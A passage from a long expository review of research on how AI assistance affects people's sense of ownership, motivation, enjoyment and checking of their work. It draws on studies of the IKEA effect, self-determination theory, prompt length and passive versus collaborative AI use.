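|---|---|---|---|
| Received a finished set | $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
| Built the set | $0.84 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Built the set and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

The difference was statistically significant only for people who built their set and left it intact. In the last experiment, people who finished an IKEA box bid $1.46, while people told to stop two steps before the end bid $0.59.

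Norton and colleagues decided who would build, and the builders followed printed instructions for a standard product. So people can come to value a thing highly without having chosen the task or had much say over the result. This gives limited support to the prediction about the analyst who has to write by hand, because the participants had volunteered for a short, harmless task and weren't forced to do something they resented. The experiments also used small samples and cheap objects.

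A bid isn't a direct measure of ownership, and researchers disagree about why the effect occurs. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) confirmed the effect and found evidence that psychological ownership is a mechanism behind it. *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, by Mochon, Norton and Ariely, connects it with competence, which would bring it closer to SDT. *When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) describes a developmental study by Marsh and colleagues that found ownership unlikely to be a main factor and pointed to people's view of themselves instead. These explanations may well overlap, since pride in finishing something can make it feel more like one's own.

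Owning a thing also makes people value it more, even if they did no work on it. In *Owning leads to valuing*, Białek, Gao and colleagues pooled 26 samples with 3,024 people and estimated this effect at about 0.57 standard deviations. Ownership alone doesn't easily explain the Lego results, because people who received a finished set bid almost as much for their partner's set as for their own.

Pelled cites studies that found the IKEA effect with presentations and software, which are closer to reports than storage boxes are. But the effect doesn't always carry over. In *MyPortfolio*, Brunner, Gamm and Mill (2022) compared financial portfolios that investors had built themselves with portfolios they hadn't. Building a portfolio made people more attached to it, but they didn't value it more or trade differently. This finding, though limited to financial decisions, is a reason for caution about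 the rest of the chain, which runs from attachment to behavior.

### Benefits and costs at work

When Pierce and colleagues wrote their working paper, managers already credited ownership with better quality and productivity, but there was little evidence for this. There is now much more. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Psychological ownership*, pooled 141 studies and found that factors related to control, knowledge and investment were associated with stronger ownership at work. Employees with stronger ownership also performed better in their assigned jobs and did more to help beyond them. Ownership still helped to predict both after the researchers accounted for employees' commitment to the organization and identification with it.

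They also found a group of causes that the original theory had left out, which they call safety. It includes trust, fair treatment, support from the organization and close relationships. This brings the theory closer to SDT, which treats relatedness as a need. An analyst who stops discussing drafts with colleagues might therefore feel less ownership of the work.

Renz (2024), in *From HR Practices to HR Performance*, reached similar conclusions from 139 studies with 351,919 people. Pay and benefits, job design and communication were linked to stronger ownership, which in turn was linked to better task performance and more favorable attitudes. Nann (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Antecedents of Psychological Ownership*, compared the three routes in consumer research. Investment and intimate knowledge had particularly strong effects, although control and investment could matter even more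 for intangible things. If that also holds for work, an analyst who approves every step of a report may feel less ownership than one who contributes ideas to it and knows it well.

None of this shows that making one report feel more like the analyst's own would improve it. Much of the workplace research is about attachment to a job or an employer, and good performers may come to feel more ownership because managers trust them with more.

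Ownership also has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues found that it is associated with territorial behavior, such as guarding ideas or information from others. Pierce and colleagues had expected this, and compared a possessive manager who won't share decisions to a child who won't share toys. They also cite earlier work that used ownership to explain why employees promote some changes and resist others. An analyst who feels strongly that a report is theirs might defend its structure after the client's question has changed, or resent a colleague's corrections. Because of the IKEA effect, they may also overrate the report and be slower to see its flaws. Less attachment could therefore make some parts of the job easier.

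### The same report, produced three ways

The two theories are easier to compare on a single case. Suppose the analyst produces an identical market report in one of three ways, having freely chosen the method each time:

- *Passive use.* The analyst writes a paragraph of instructions, skims the result and sends it.
- *Collaborative use.* The analyst supplies interview notes and a hypothesis, rejects two outlines, questions the figures and rewrites the main argument.
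- *Human plans, AI drafts.* The analyst decides what the report will argue, what evidence would count and how the sections fit together. The agent finds the figures and writes the text, which the analyst reads once and barely changes.

The contrast between passive and collaborative use resembles the one in an experiment that Penn State describes, in which some participants worked actively with AI on a writing task and others copied and pasted its answers. The scores below only illustrate how the theories apply and don't come from that experiment or any other data.

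| | Passive use | Collaborative use | Human plans, AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (need) | High | High | High |
| Competence (need) | Low | High | High |
| Relatedness (need) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Control (route) | Low | High | Medium |
| Intimate knowledge (route) | Low | High | Medium |
| Investment of the self (route) | Low | High | Medium |
| Do the theories disagree? | Yes, on autonomy and control | No | Partly, on competence and knowledge |

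Relatedness stays the same because the example assumes the same contact with colleagues throughout. Collaborative use does well on both theories. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* also uses SDT to argue that good collaboration, in which people guide and refine the AI's output, supports autonomy. But this depends on the analyst choosing to work that way. If the firm imposed the same procedure step by step against the analyst's wishes, autonomy would be low even though all three routes to ownership would remain open.

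When the analyst uses AI passively, SDT and ownership theory differ on how free the analyst is, but both imply that something is missing, since competence is also low. They would differ more if the analyst took the polished report as a sign of their own skill, as Cao and colleagues' argument suggests some people might. Autonomy and competence would then both be high, so SDT would predict little loss of motivation, while ownership theory would still predict that the report doesn't feel like the analyst's own.

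When the analyst plans and the AI drafts, the analyst may feel skilled because they made the decisions that needed the most judgment. They know the argument well, but not the figures that support it. Pierce and colleagues allow that people can feel ownership of only part of something, and that could easily happen here. The analyst may feel that the recommendation is theirs and the table on page 19 is the AI's, although the recommendation depends on the table.

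## How AI assistance changes the feeling of ownership

Researchers have measured how much ownership people feel over work done with and without AI. In each comparison, people feel that the AI-assisted work is less theirs. The size of the loss varies a great deal and depends mostly on how much the person still contributes.

### How much ownership people lose

Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, varied that contribution. In their first experiment, 31 online workers each produced four short stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns, such as house, grandpa and mug. They wrote one story themselves. For each of the others, they had to write a prompt of a set length for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model. After each story, participants rated their personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional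 connection from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged these ratings into one ownership score and also asked how demanding the work was.

| What the participant wrote | Ownership | Mental demand | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 | 2.68 | 3.39 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 | 3.90 | 3.94 |
| The whole story, without AI | 6.29 | 4.10 | 4.35 |

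When people wrote a three-word prompt, their ownership scores were close to 1, the lowest possible. Longer prompts raised ownership a lot, but only up to a point. In a second experiment with 34 new participants, ownership was 6.19 for stories people wrote alone and 4.69 for stories from a prompt of 150 to 200 words. When the prompt had to be 200 to 250 words, at least as long as the finished story, ownership was 4.54. People wrote as much as they would have without AI but still felt 1.65 points less ownership.

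The analyst with the thirty-page report is near the bottom of this range, because a 100-word paragraph is about 1% of a 10,000-word report, while three words are about 2% of one of these stories. However, Joshi and Vogel chose stories because creative writing demands a lot of personal investment, so the analyst may have less of a feeling of ownership to lose.

*Who Owns the Text?* studied work closer to the analyst's. Each of its 176 participants wrote a partnership email without AI, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a style coach. Both assistants used GPT-4o and suggested one sentence at a time, only when the writer asked. On the same ownership score, the proposal was 1.03 points below the email and the cover letter 0.85 below, even though only about 30% of the words in the assisted drafts came from the AI.

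Each type of assistance was used for a different type of document, though, so some of the difference may come from the documents. A cover letter is about the writer's own career and would probably feel more personal than a partnership email if people wrote both without AI. If so, the actual loss of ownership is larger than 0.85.

Programmers borrowed code from the internet long before AI, so it is useful to compare AI with an ordinary search. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave computer science students half an hour for three short programming tasks. One group could use ChatGPT and the other could use Google with its AI features turned off. Among the 55 students analysed, the ChatGPT group scored 89% and the Google group 69%. But the ChatGPT group said only 44.6% of the code they submitted was their own, while the Google group claimed 80.8%.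 On a five-point scale of psychological ownership, the ChatGPT group averaged 2.92 and the Google group 4.30.

The ChatGPT average combines two very different ways of working. Fifteen of the 29 students pasted in the task and accepted the answer. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar don't report ownership separately for the two, but if the 14 claimed as much of their code as the Google group did, the 15 who pasted must have claimed roughly 11% on average. Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, which fits such a split. Having ChatGPT available may matter much less than using it passively. But the students chose how to use it, so those who pasted may have cared less about the tasks from the start.

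The table below shows each loss as a percentage of its scale's full range, so a fall from the top of the scale to the bottom would be 100%.

| Study | What the AI did | Loss of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and Vogel | Wrote a story from a 3-word prompt | 75% |
| Bergh and Vassar | Answered whatever programming students asked | 35% |
| Joshi and Vogel | Wrote a story from a prompt of 150 to 200 words | 25–29% |
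| *Who Owns the Text?* | Suggested sentences for a proposal | 17% |
| *Who Owns the Text?* | Suggested sentences for a cover letter | 14% |

The tasks and samples differ too much to compare precisely, but the losses in felt ownership are large by the standards of psychology. In the programming experiment, the difference on the five-point scale was 1.11 standard deviations.

Some of these measures also capture beliefs about who wrote the code. If a student pastes in the task, accepts the answer and says that 10% of the code is theirs, that is a fairly accurate account, and the student could believe it without caring either way. The five-point scale is better evidence of a change in feeling.

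The score that Joshi and Vogel used, and that *Who Owns the Text?* adopted, has a different problem. It can't test the link from ownership to responsibility, because one of its four ratings measures responsibility. People answered the four questions very consistently (0.96 on an index where 1 is the maximum), so felt responsibility must have fallen largely in step with the other ratings. Accountability held up better in Seo and colleagues' study of code, but the tasks may explain that difference, since little depends on being responsible for a made-up story.

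### Signing work that feels like someone else's

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence that people sign AI-written text without feeling that it is theirs. The effect is named after the practice of publishing a hired writer's work as one's own. In the first study, in July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 30 people each prepared four postcards from New York and published them on a website. They wrote one postcard themselves. For another they could change up to 30 words of an AI-written text, for a third they chose among three AI-written texts, and for the fourth they were given one.

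When asked who each text should belong to, participants placed all three AI-written postcards much closer to the AI than the one they had written themselves. But when they filled in the author field on the website, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI for any given method, and most entered just their own name.

The effect was much weaker in the second study, in which 96 people chose the author from a list that included the AI, and 71 credited it. A blank author field probably leads people to type their own name out of habit, whereas a list reminds them that they could name the AI. Participants also received a postcard supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, although the AI had written that one too. Slightly more people, 79, credited Sasha, and participants felt less ownership of Sasha's text than of the AI's. Some explained that AI is a tool, and one pointed out that nobody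 credits Word or Google Docs.

By 2026, at least some people were more willing to share credit. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, only two of the 29 students in the ChatGPT group claimed sole authorship of their code, and 11 said they would name ChatGPT as a co-author or the main author. The students chose from a researcher's list of options, so their answers don't show what they would write on an assignment.

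In the second postcard study, the correlation between how much people felt a text belonged to the AI and whether they credited the AI was only 0.24, so a signature is weak evidence of who people feel owns a text. Consulting reports rarely have a field for crediting an AI, so the analyst's situation is more like filling in a blank author field than choosing from a list.

### Why people disown the work

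The most obvious explanation is that people do less. In Joshi and Vogel's first experiment, ownership rose with prompt length, reported effort and mental demand. But effort can't be the whole explanation. There was no significant difference in mental demand or effort between writing a prompt of 150 to 200 words and writing the story, yet ownership was 1.72 points lower with the prompt. Participants who wrote these prompts supplied most of the plot but lacked the final say over the words, because they could submit only one prompt and couldn't change the story that came back.

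A little control over a finished text doesn't seem to make up for this. In the first postcard study, people who could edit 30 words felt more in control than people who just received a text, but they didn't feel significantly more ownership. Choosing among three texts made no significant difference to either feeling. Draxler and colleagues had only 30 participants, so they could have missed a small benefit. However, people who felt more in control of a postcard also tended to feel more ownership of it.

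Wei and colleagues found something similar in their survey, which compared tasks that felt like people's own with tasks that didn't. Respondents didn't feel that work was theirs when they had only approved it. One said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." They kept their sense of ownership when they led the process, went back and forth with the AI or rewrote its output. The sample was too small and biased to show how common these experiences are, but they are consistent with the experiments. Approving a text or making small changes to it leaves the AI's main decisions in place.

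Respondents also disowned what they couldn't understand. One felt that an AI-written text wasn't theirs because they didn't know enough about the topic to judge it, which fits the idea that intimate knowledge is a route to ownership. The programming experiment shows that people can lack this knowledge even immediately after submitting their work. At that point, 85% of the Google group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. Two days later, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the Google group. Bergh and Vassar treat weak recall and weak ownership as two signs of the same disengagement. The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the tasks, an average of 16 minutes compared with 24, so part of the difference in recall may come from less exposure to the code.

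Survey respondents also complained that AI-written emails sounded vanilla or artificial, and nothing like themselves. People can also feel less ownership of shared work when others delegate parts of it to AI. One respondent was proud of a project at first, but became less so as the deadline approached and students used AI for more and more of it.

These findings fit the three routes of ownership theory well and support the claim that delegation weakens ownership. They provide less evidence about SDT. None of the experiments measured whether AI use met people's needs, so they don't support the claim that unmet needs cause the weaker ownership.

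### Owning work that one couldn't do alone

One version of the SDT explanation is that delegation weakens ownership by making people feel less capable. If so, people should feel the most ownership of work they could have done themselves. Wei and colleagues' survey allows only a rough test of this prediction, but they found the reverse. Asked whether they could have done the task without AI, 42% of people answered "definitely yes" for the task that felt like their own, compared with 63% for the task that didn't.

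People felt some of the strongest ownership over work they couldn't have done without AI. Two respondents had long wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but couldn't draw. AI produced the illustrations they had imagined, and one felt that making the work honored their younger self. Another compared using AI to directing a paralegal, and added that directing was their job.

These answers count against the idea that people feel ownership only of what they have the skill to produce. Competence in SDT's sense may still play a role, because a writer who can't draw may feel far more effective with an illustrated book than without one. AI would then have met the need for competence instead of frustrating it. Many of the disowned tasks were also routine, so people may have disowned them because they were trivial, regardless of how AI affected their sense of skill. At most 57 people described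 each kind of task, so the difference between 42% and 63% amounts to about a dozen people.

Being able to judge the result seems to matter more. The would-be authors couldn't draw, but they could tell whether a picture matched the one in their heads, whereas the respondent who couldn't evaluate the AI's text disowned it.

Differences in expertise make it hard to test whether ownership leads to better checking. An analyst who knows the market can judge an AI-written report on it, so they are more likely to feel that the report is theirs. They are also more likely to notice that a competitor's revenue is from the wrong year. Ownership and good checking could therefore be correlated among analysts with different levels of expertise, even if neither affected the other.

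### What restores ownership

If longer prompts increase ownership, software could encourage people to write them. Joshi and Vogel tried this in a third experiment in 2024, with 156 people. Participants had to hold down the submit button for up to 20 seconds if their prompt was short, and the wait fell to zero as the prompt approached 150 words. The average prompt grew from 35 words to 77. A maximum wait of 60 seconds worked no better. Some participants always wrote long prompts and barely noticed the delay, while others preferred to hold the button rather than write more.

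Unlike that experiment, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026) measured ownership. On a scale from 0 to 100, its 29 participants reported a median ownership of 28.25 for an AI-written story when they used an ordinary interface. The median rose to 41 when they had to hold the button, and to 47.5 when they had to move a slider up and down, as many as 225 times for the shortest prompts. On the same scale, the people who wrote stories by themselves in the 2024 experiments would have scored about 87. The extra effort therefore closed very roughly a fifth to a third of the gap between using the ordinary interface and writing alone. Everyone used the ordinary interface first, so some of the increase may come from practice.

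The slider worked even though moving it contributes nothing to the story. It gave people a reason to write more, and the median prompt grew from 15 words to 49. But one participant felt a slightly deeper connection to the story simply "since I sort of had to work for it", which resembles the IKEA effect. This suggests that software could increase ownership by wasting people's time, which would be bad for an employer. Participants also found both techniques more frustrating.

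A follow-up with 30 new people suggests that thinking matters more for ownership than typing does. Whenever they stopped writing, the software showed an AI-generated question about how they could expand the prompt, such as how the relationship between the characters influences the story. Median prompts reached 155 words with the button and 150.5 with the slider, about 100 more than in the first group, but ownership was not significantly higher. Median ownership with the button was 59, compared with 41 in the first group, so the questions may have helped, but the samples were too small to establish this. Joshi and Vogel found that mental demand predicted ownership better than prompt length did. An analyst who has to work out what a report should argue might therefore feel that it is more theirs, while padding the instructions with boilerplate probably wouldn't have that effect.

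Personalization is less demanding for the user. In *Who Owns the Text?*, half of the participants gave the software a sample of their writing, and the AI imitated its style. This raised ownership by 0.43 points, a little under half of the loss. The benefit appeared greater for the cover letter than for the proposal. Without the sample, the AI tended to use stock phrases about innovative mindsets and a company's vision.

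Draxler and colleagues, by contrast, found no effect of personalization on ownership of the postcards. Their study was much smaller, and it compared a model trained on each person's writing with an ordinary model that participants believed had been trained on it. In *Who Owns the Text?*, only the personalized group supplied a sample, so they may have felt more ownership partly because they knew the AI had used their writing. Both results could be correct if believing that the AI learned from one's writing matters more than the style it produces. The studies also differ because a familiar-sounding sentence becomes part of a draft that someone is already writing, whereas a whole postcard is still someone else's work even when the style matches.

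Whether people start a task alone or with AI may also affect their feeling of ownership. *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment on this by Moran Lazar and colleagues with 403 employees of the fashion company H&M. The employees had 15 minutes to come up with ideas for using shop space more sustainably and another 15 to select and explain one. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o throughout, to start with it and finish alone, or to start alone and then use it. *Ideas Are a Dime a Dozen with GenAI*, the abstract of a Technion seminar about the experiment, describes the concern that AI makes ideas easy to produce, but employees may not feel enough ownership of them to promote them within the company.

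Time for independent work increased ownership, especially when employees came up with the first idea themselves. Those who felt more ownership were more willing to promote their proposal through the company's innovation program. This is the best evidence that ownership of AI-assisted work can differ among employees on a task that matters to their employer. However, Nordqvist gives no figures for the size of the effect. Every group used AI at some point, so the experiment can't show how much of the original loss of ownership an independent start recovers. Employees rated their willingness immediately afterwards, and nobody tracked whether they later promoted their proposals.

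The results about order help explain why small edits to a finished postcard did so little. A person who starts alone makes the first decisions, and the AI then works within them. But this advantage can disappear later. Some H&M employees found that the AI's elaboration made their idea more generic and less connected to their own experience, while others added their expertise to an idea that had started with the AI. An analyst could begin with their own hypothesis and end up with a report they don't recognize as their own.

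A bad AI draft can also strengthen a person's feeling of ownership. Some of Wei and colleagues' respondents felt more ownership when the AI failed, because rejecting its output showed them what they wanted instead. If that is right, better models may remove one source of ownership by giving people less to reject.

### Ownership and checking in these studies

None of these studies measured how carefully people checked the AI's output. Joshi and Vogel's participants had nothing to check, because the stories were fictional and couldn't be changed. Lazar and colleagues asked H&M's employees about promoting ideas, not about looking for flaws in them. Bergh and Vassar recorded how long students spent on each task, and three students in the ChatGPT group finished the hardest one in less than a minute, which left little time to read the code. But the group's average score was 89%, so accepting ChatGPT's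 answers usually worked.

The edit counts in *Who Owns the Text?* are the closest thing to a measure of checking. People made fewer edits when they had AI suggestions, although they spent about as long on the task. They may have checked less because the work felt less theirs, but it could also be, more simply, that they had typed fewer of the sentences and so had fewer of their own slips to correct.

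The comparison between personalized and ordinary suggestions is more useful, because both groups wrote the same documents with the same tool. The personalized group felt more ownership, but they made about as many edits as the other group, and the share of AI-written text in their drafts was five percentage points higher. If ownership made people more careful, they should have revised more or accepted less. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because editing for style is different from searching for errors, and sentences that sound right need less rewriting. But it does suggest a risk that an agent writing in the analyst's own style could make the report feel more like theirs while giving them less reason to look closely at page 19.

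## How AI assistance changes enjoyment, confidence and meaning

When delegation leaves people's needs unmet, SDT predicts that they will feel less ownership of the work. It also predicts that they will enjoy the work less and feel less capable, especially while the AI is doing most of it. Experiments support the prediction about feeling capable. They give less support to the one about enjoyment, because people often enjoy an easy task while it lasts and then lose interest in the next one they have to do themselves.

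### Motivation falls after the AI is gone

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four studies with more than 3,500 participants, reported in Harvard Business Review. Participants did office tasks, such as drafting emails, writing Facebook posts and brainstorming, with or without generative AI. They then did a different task without AI. The AI improved the first piece of work. For example, performance reviews written with its help were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone.

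When people who had used AI moved on to a task without it, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by an average of 20%. Both measures stayed fairly steady among people who worked without AI throughout, so the change can't simply be due to a duller second task.

People's sense of control fell when they worked with AI and returned when they worked alone. Wu and colleagues describe this feeling of being the main agent of one's work as a key component of intrinsic motivation. On a simple SDT account, motivation should therefore have been low during the AI-assisted task and recovered along with control, but it fell as control returned.

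The researchers argue that AI removes the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the stimulating parts, and that people notice the difference when they go back to working alone. This could explain why an AI-assisted task is dull, but not why the next task is even duller, since people then do the demanding parts themselves again.

The studies measured boredom with one unaided task that followed an AI-assisted one. In the Fortune article *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, Braun (2025) made a broader claim than the studies support, writing that AI makes employees bored with their jobs. Employees who switch between working with and without AI might feel bored with unaided tasks several times a day, while those who use AI for everything might rarely feel this.

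There is also some behavioural evidence. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 participants in total. Some participants had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 while they worked through fraction problems or reading questions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or answering wrongly. Like the eight free minutes in Deci's puzzle experiment, this shows how long people keep going when they have little outside reason to.

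| Experiment | Problems skipped after losing AI | Problems skipped by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the effect. Participants had to solve at least three of the twelve practice problems to stay in the analysis, and those with AI could do that without understanding fractions. The second experiment screened participants with a test beforehand instead, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The reading experiment also tested participants beforehand, but it found a clear difference. Still, skipping can reflect skill as well as motivation. People who had used AI also solved fewer of the final problems, and some may have skipped because they'd had less practice.

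### People enjoyed copying but doubted themselves

Lee, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2026) found the other result that a simple SDT account gets wrong. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes their experiment, which compared passive and collaborative AI use among about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management. Each participant received writing tasks that resembled their own job. For the first task, the researchers randomly assigned participants to write without AI, collaborate with it, or copy and paste its answer. Everyone did the second task without AI.

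After the first task, passive users reported nearly 20% less ownership than people who had written manually. They also rated the meaningfulness of their work and their self-efficacy nearly 10% lower. Self-efficacy in this experiment meant confidence in doing the work without AI, so it is close to what SDT calls competence. But passive users rated their enjoyment of the task and their satisfaction with the result up to 29% higher.

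The same people felt that the text was less theirs and enjoyed producing it more. Ownership theory can explain the weaker ownership, because pasting an answer involves little control, knowledge or investment. The greater enjoyment is awkward for the third link in the chain, where weaker ownership lowers motivation, but only if enjoyment is expected to fall with ownership.

When passive users had to write the second text themselves, their enjoyment and satisfaction dropped sharply, and they ended up 21% less satisfied with the result than people who had written both texts manually. Their self-efficacy and sense of meaning also stayed low for the rest of the experiment, which took only 20 to 30 minutes in total. Some of their dissatisfaction may have been justified. They had just submitted a polished AI text, which gave them a new standard for their own writing, and their own text may really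 have been worse.

The loss of meaning may affect checking more than the gain in enjoyment does. People probably check work more because they think it is important (identified regulation) than because they enjoy it, and a person who finds the work less purposeful has less reason to think it important. So the third link could fail for enjoyment and still hold for identified regulation. Lee and colleagues' results are compatible with this but don't establish it, because passive use lowered both ownership and meaning, and either could have fallen without the other.

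*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) also found that, among 408 participants, those who used AI for a task reported less meaning and less ownership than those who did it manually. High job satisfaction protected people from these losses, so an analyst who likes the job as a whole may be able to delegate one report without finding the job less meaningful.

### Creative work that people remember making

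In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 651 regular AI users in the United States and Britain to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. Writing and visual art were the most common choices, and most people hadn't been paid for the work. The ratings below come from the second of three studies, which had 250 British participants. Authenticity is how much people felt like themselves while making the work.

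| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Made alone | Made with AI | Gap after adjusting for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 6.21 | 4.97 | Remains |
| Positive feelings | 5.47 | 4.56 | Remains |
| Intrinsic motivation | 4.81 | 4.21 | Disappears |
| Quality of the work | 5.38 | 4.92 | Disappears |

Carson and colleagues' participants remembered AI-assisted work as a less positive experience, whereas Lee and colleagues' passive users enjoyed themselves more. These findings are compatible, partly because the studies used different scales. Carson and colleagues asked whether people had felt, for example, inspired or proud, and someone can enjoy pasting in an email without feeling either. The tasks also differed. Lee and colleagues assigned office writing, while Carson and colleagues' participants recalled projects that most of them had done without pay, presumably because they wanted to. In the reward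 experiments, undermining was clearest for tasks that people already liked. The same may apply to AI, since an analyst who loves building an argument has more enjoyment to lose than one who dislikes it.

The last column of the table is a bigger problem for the chain. People put less effort into the work they made with AI, and the gap in intrinsic motivation disappeared once Carson and colleagues adjusted for effort. AI may lower motivation by reducing effort, in which case the adjustment hides a real effect. Or people may work hardest on the projects they care about and give the others to AI. Either way, the comparison provides no evidence that AI harms intrinsic motivation beyond its connection with effort. Reduced effort doesn't seem to explain the loss of ownership, since ownership fell in Joshi and Vogel's first story experiment even when people put in about as much effort as they did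 without AI. If effort accounts for the loss of motivation but not the loss of ownership, one loss is unlikely to be the main cause of the other. This is only a hint, because the two studies are quite different.

Carson and colleagues think self-determination theory largely explains their results, because people feel authentic when they act autonomously and AI turns the creator into something more like a curator. They didn't measure autonomy, but they did measure how much of their own love people saw in each work, which statistically accounted for about 55% of the gap in authenticity. In the third study, they tried to raise or lower that feeling, but it barely changed, so they couldn't show that it makes people feel more authentic.

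The kinds of projects people recalled also differed. In the second study, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or DIY project as the work they had made alone, compared with 25 for the work they had made with AI. Attitudes to AI may also have affected how people remembered their work. People had felt less authentic the more central AI had been to a work, but the correlation was only −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the differences between people. If the AI's contributions had hindered self-expression, one would expect a stronger correlation. Participants may have been reacting partly to the idea of having used AI at all, and they did report slightly more guilt about it (1.84 compared with 1.41).

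### The contrast explanation

The results from Wu and colleagues and from Lee and colleagues have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve psychological needs. People judge an experience against the ones just before it, so a task may seem dull because the previous one was pleasant.

Shin and Grant (2019), in *Bored by Interest*, tested this idea on ordinary work before ChatGPT existed. They asked 105 salespeople at a department store in Seoul how interesting they found each of their six main tasks, such as selling, managing inventory and handling returns. Their supervisors rated how well each person did each task. Salespeople who found one task extremely interesting did worse at their other tasks than those whose favorite was moderately interesting.

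Shin and Grant also ran a laboratory experiment to test whether the favorite task caused the poor work elsewhere, since a survey like this can't establish cause. Participants did two tasks in a row. Those who began with a highly interesting task did worse on the second one if it was uninteresting, but not if it was interesting. Boredom statistically explained the difference, while mental depletion and thoughts left over from the first task did not.

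The contrast between tasks explains both results that are hard to reconcile with SDT. In Wu and colleagues' studies, motivation could fall while control rose because motivation depended little on control and mostly on how the unaided task compared with the one before. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, enjoyment could rise while ownership fell because the enjoyment came from ease. Yin, one of the researchers, similarly attributes the initial burst of enjoyment to people doing the task well with little effort, and says this made them reluctant to do it manually.

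The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because Shin and Grant's first task was fascinating, while copying an AI's answer is merely easy. Liu and colleagues propose a version based on effort instead of interest. They suggest that when AI finishes a task in seconds, people come to expect such tasks to take less time, so doing them unaided feels harder. They compare this to how people get used to improvements in their lives and stop noticing them. Each time someone delegates, unaided work would become less attractive and further delegation more tempting. The skipped problems are consistent with this mechanism, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure how long people expected tasks to take.

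If either version is right, delegation could lead to poor checking for reasons unrelated to ownership. Suppose the analyst has spent a pleasant hour on other things while the agent wrote the report. Checking a figure on page 19 against the competitor's accounts would then feel tedious by contrast, even to an analyst who felt strongly that the report was theirs. Wu and colleagues advise companies to schedule demanding solo work before AI-assisted work, which ought to avoid the contrast. This doesn't help with checking, because the analyst can't check a report before the agent has written it.

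### How self-determination theory could explain the same results

SDT's defenders can reply that people need to feel competent as well as in control. Lee and colleagues found that passive users lost confidence in doing the work without AI and didn't regain it during the second task. Someone who gets control back but now doubts their ability could well become less motivated. Yin adds that people see the AI do the job well and feel unneeded. This is SDT's best reply, but it combines a loss of motivation in one set of experiments with a loss of confidence in another, so it remains unclear whether the people who lost confidence were the ones who lost interest.

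A vignette experiment shows how AI help can threaten people's sense of competence. In *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to imagine taking longer than usual to write code for a new feature. In one version, the participants asked an AI agent called CoCreator to take over. In the other, the agent remarked on the delay and offered to take over. Either way, the agent would write the code and share it with the team without the person reviewing it.

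People who imagined the unrequested offer reported a greater loss of confidence in their own competence (4.21 on a seven-point scale) than those who imagined asking for help (3.45). They were also less satisfied with the agent (3.14 compared with 4.23). In both versions, the agent did the same work and the person had the same lack of control over it. *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* uses SDT as its framework, which explains this better than contrast does because no easy task came before a hard one. In terms of cognitive evaluation theory, people can take an unrequested offer as a sign of their own incompetence.

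In this case, though, the agent practically told the user they were slow, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hearing that from the effect of an unrequested offer. Loss of confidence also explains only part of the dissatisfaction. In Diebel and colleagues' regressions, the unrequested offer raised the loss of confidence by 0.85 points, and each of those points lowered satisfaction by 0.28. This accounts for 0.24 points of a total effect on satisfaction of about 1.3. People may simply dislike interruptions. The participants also didn't write any code or lose a real task to an agent. The analyst asked for the report, so their situation is closer to the milder version of the story.

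Another reply distinguishes control from autonomy. People who have just had an AI assistant may feel that working without it is an imposed restriction. They would then be in control of the task but not doing it willingly, and SDT would predict low motivation. However, the people who never had AI worked under the same restriction and didn't lose motivation. The restriction must have lowered motivation only in those who had something to compare it with, so this defense of SDT depends on the contrast explanation.

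An SDT researcher could say that the enjoyment passive users reported was relief. People can be pleased to finish a task quickly without finding it interesting, and they probably wouldn't paste AI-written emails in their free time for pleasure. This explanation is plausible, and a free-choice test like Deci's could check it. But SDT researchers often measure intrinsic motivation by asking people how much they enjoyed something, so they can't treat a predicted fall in those ratings as evidence of lower intrinsic motivation and then explain a rise as relief.

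The competence reply and the contrast explanation do make different predictions, which researchers could test by changing the two-task experiment:

| Change to the experiment | If lost confidence lowers motivation | If contrast lowers motivation |
|---|---|---|
| A simple template, not AI, makes the first task easy | Smaller loss | Similar loss |
| The unaided task is very interesting | Loss remains | Little or no loss |
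| People learn that their unaided work is good | Smaller loss | Loss remains |

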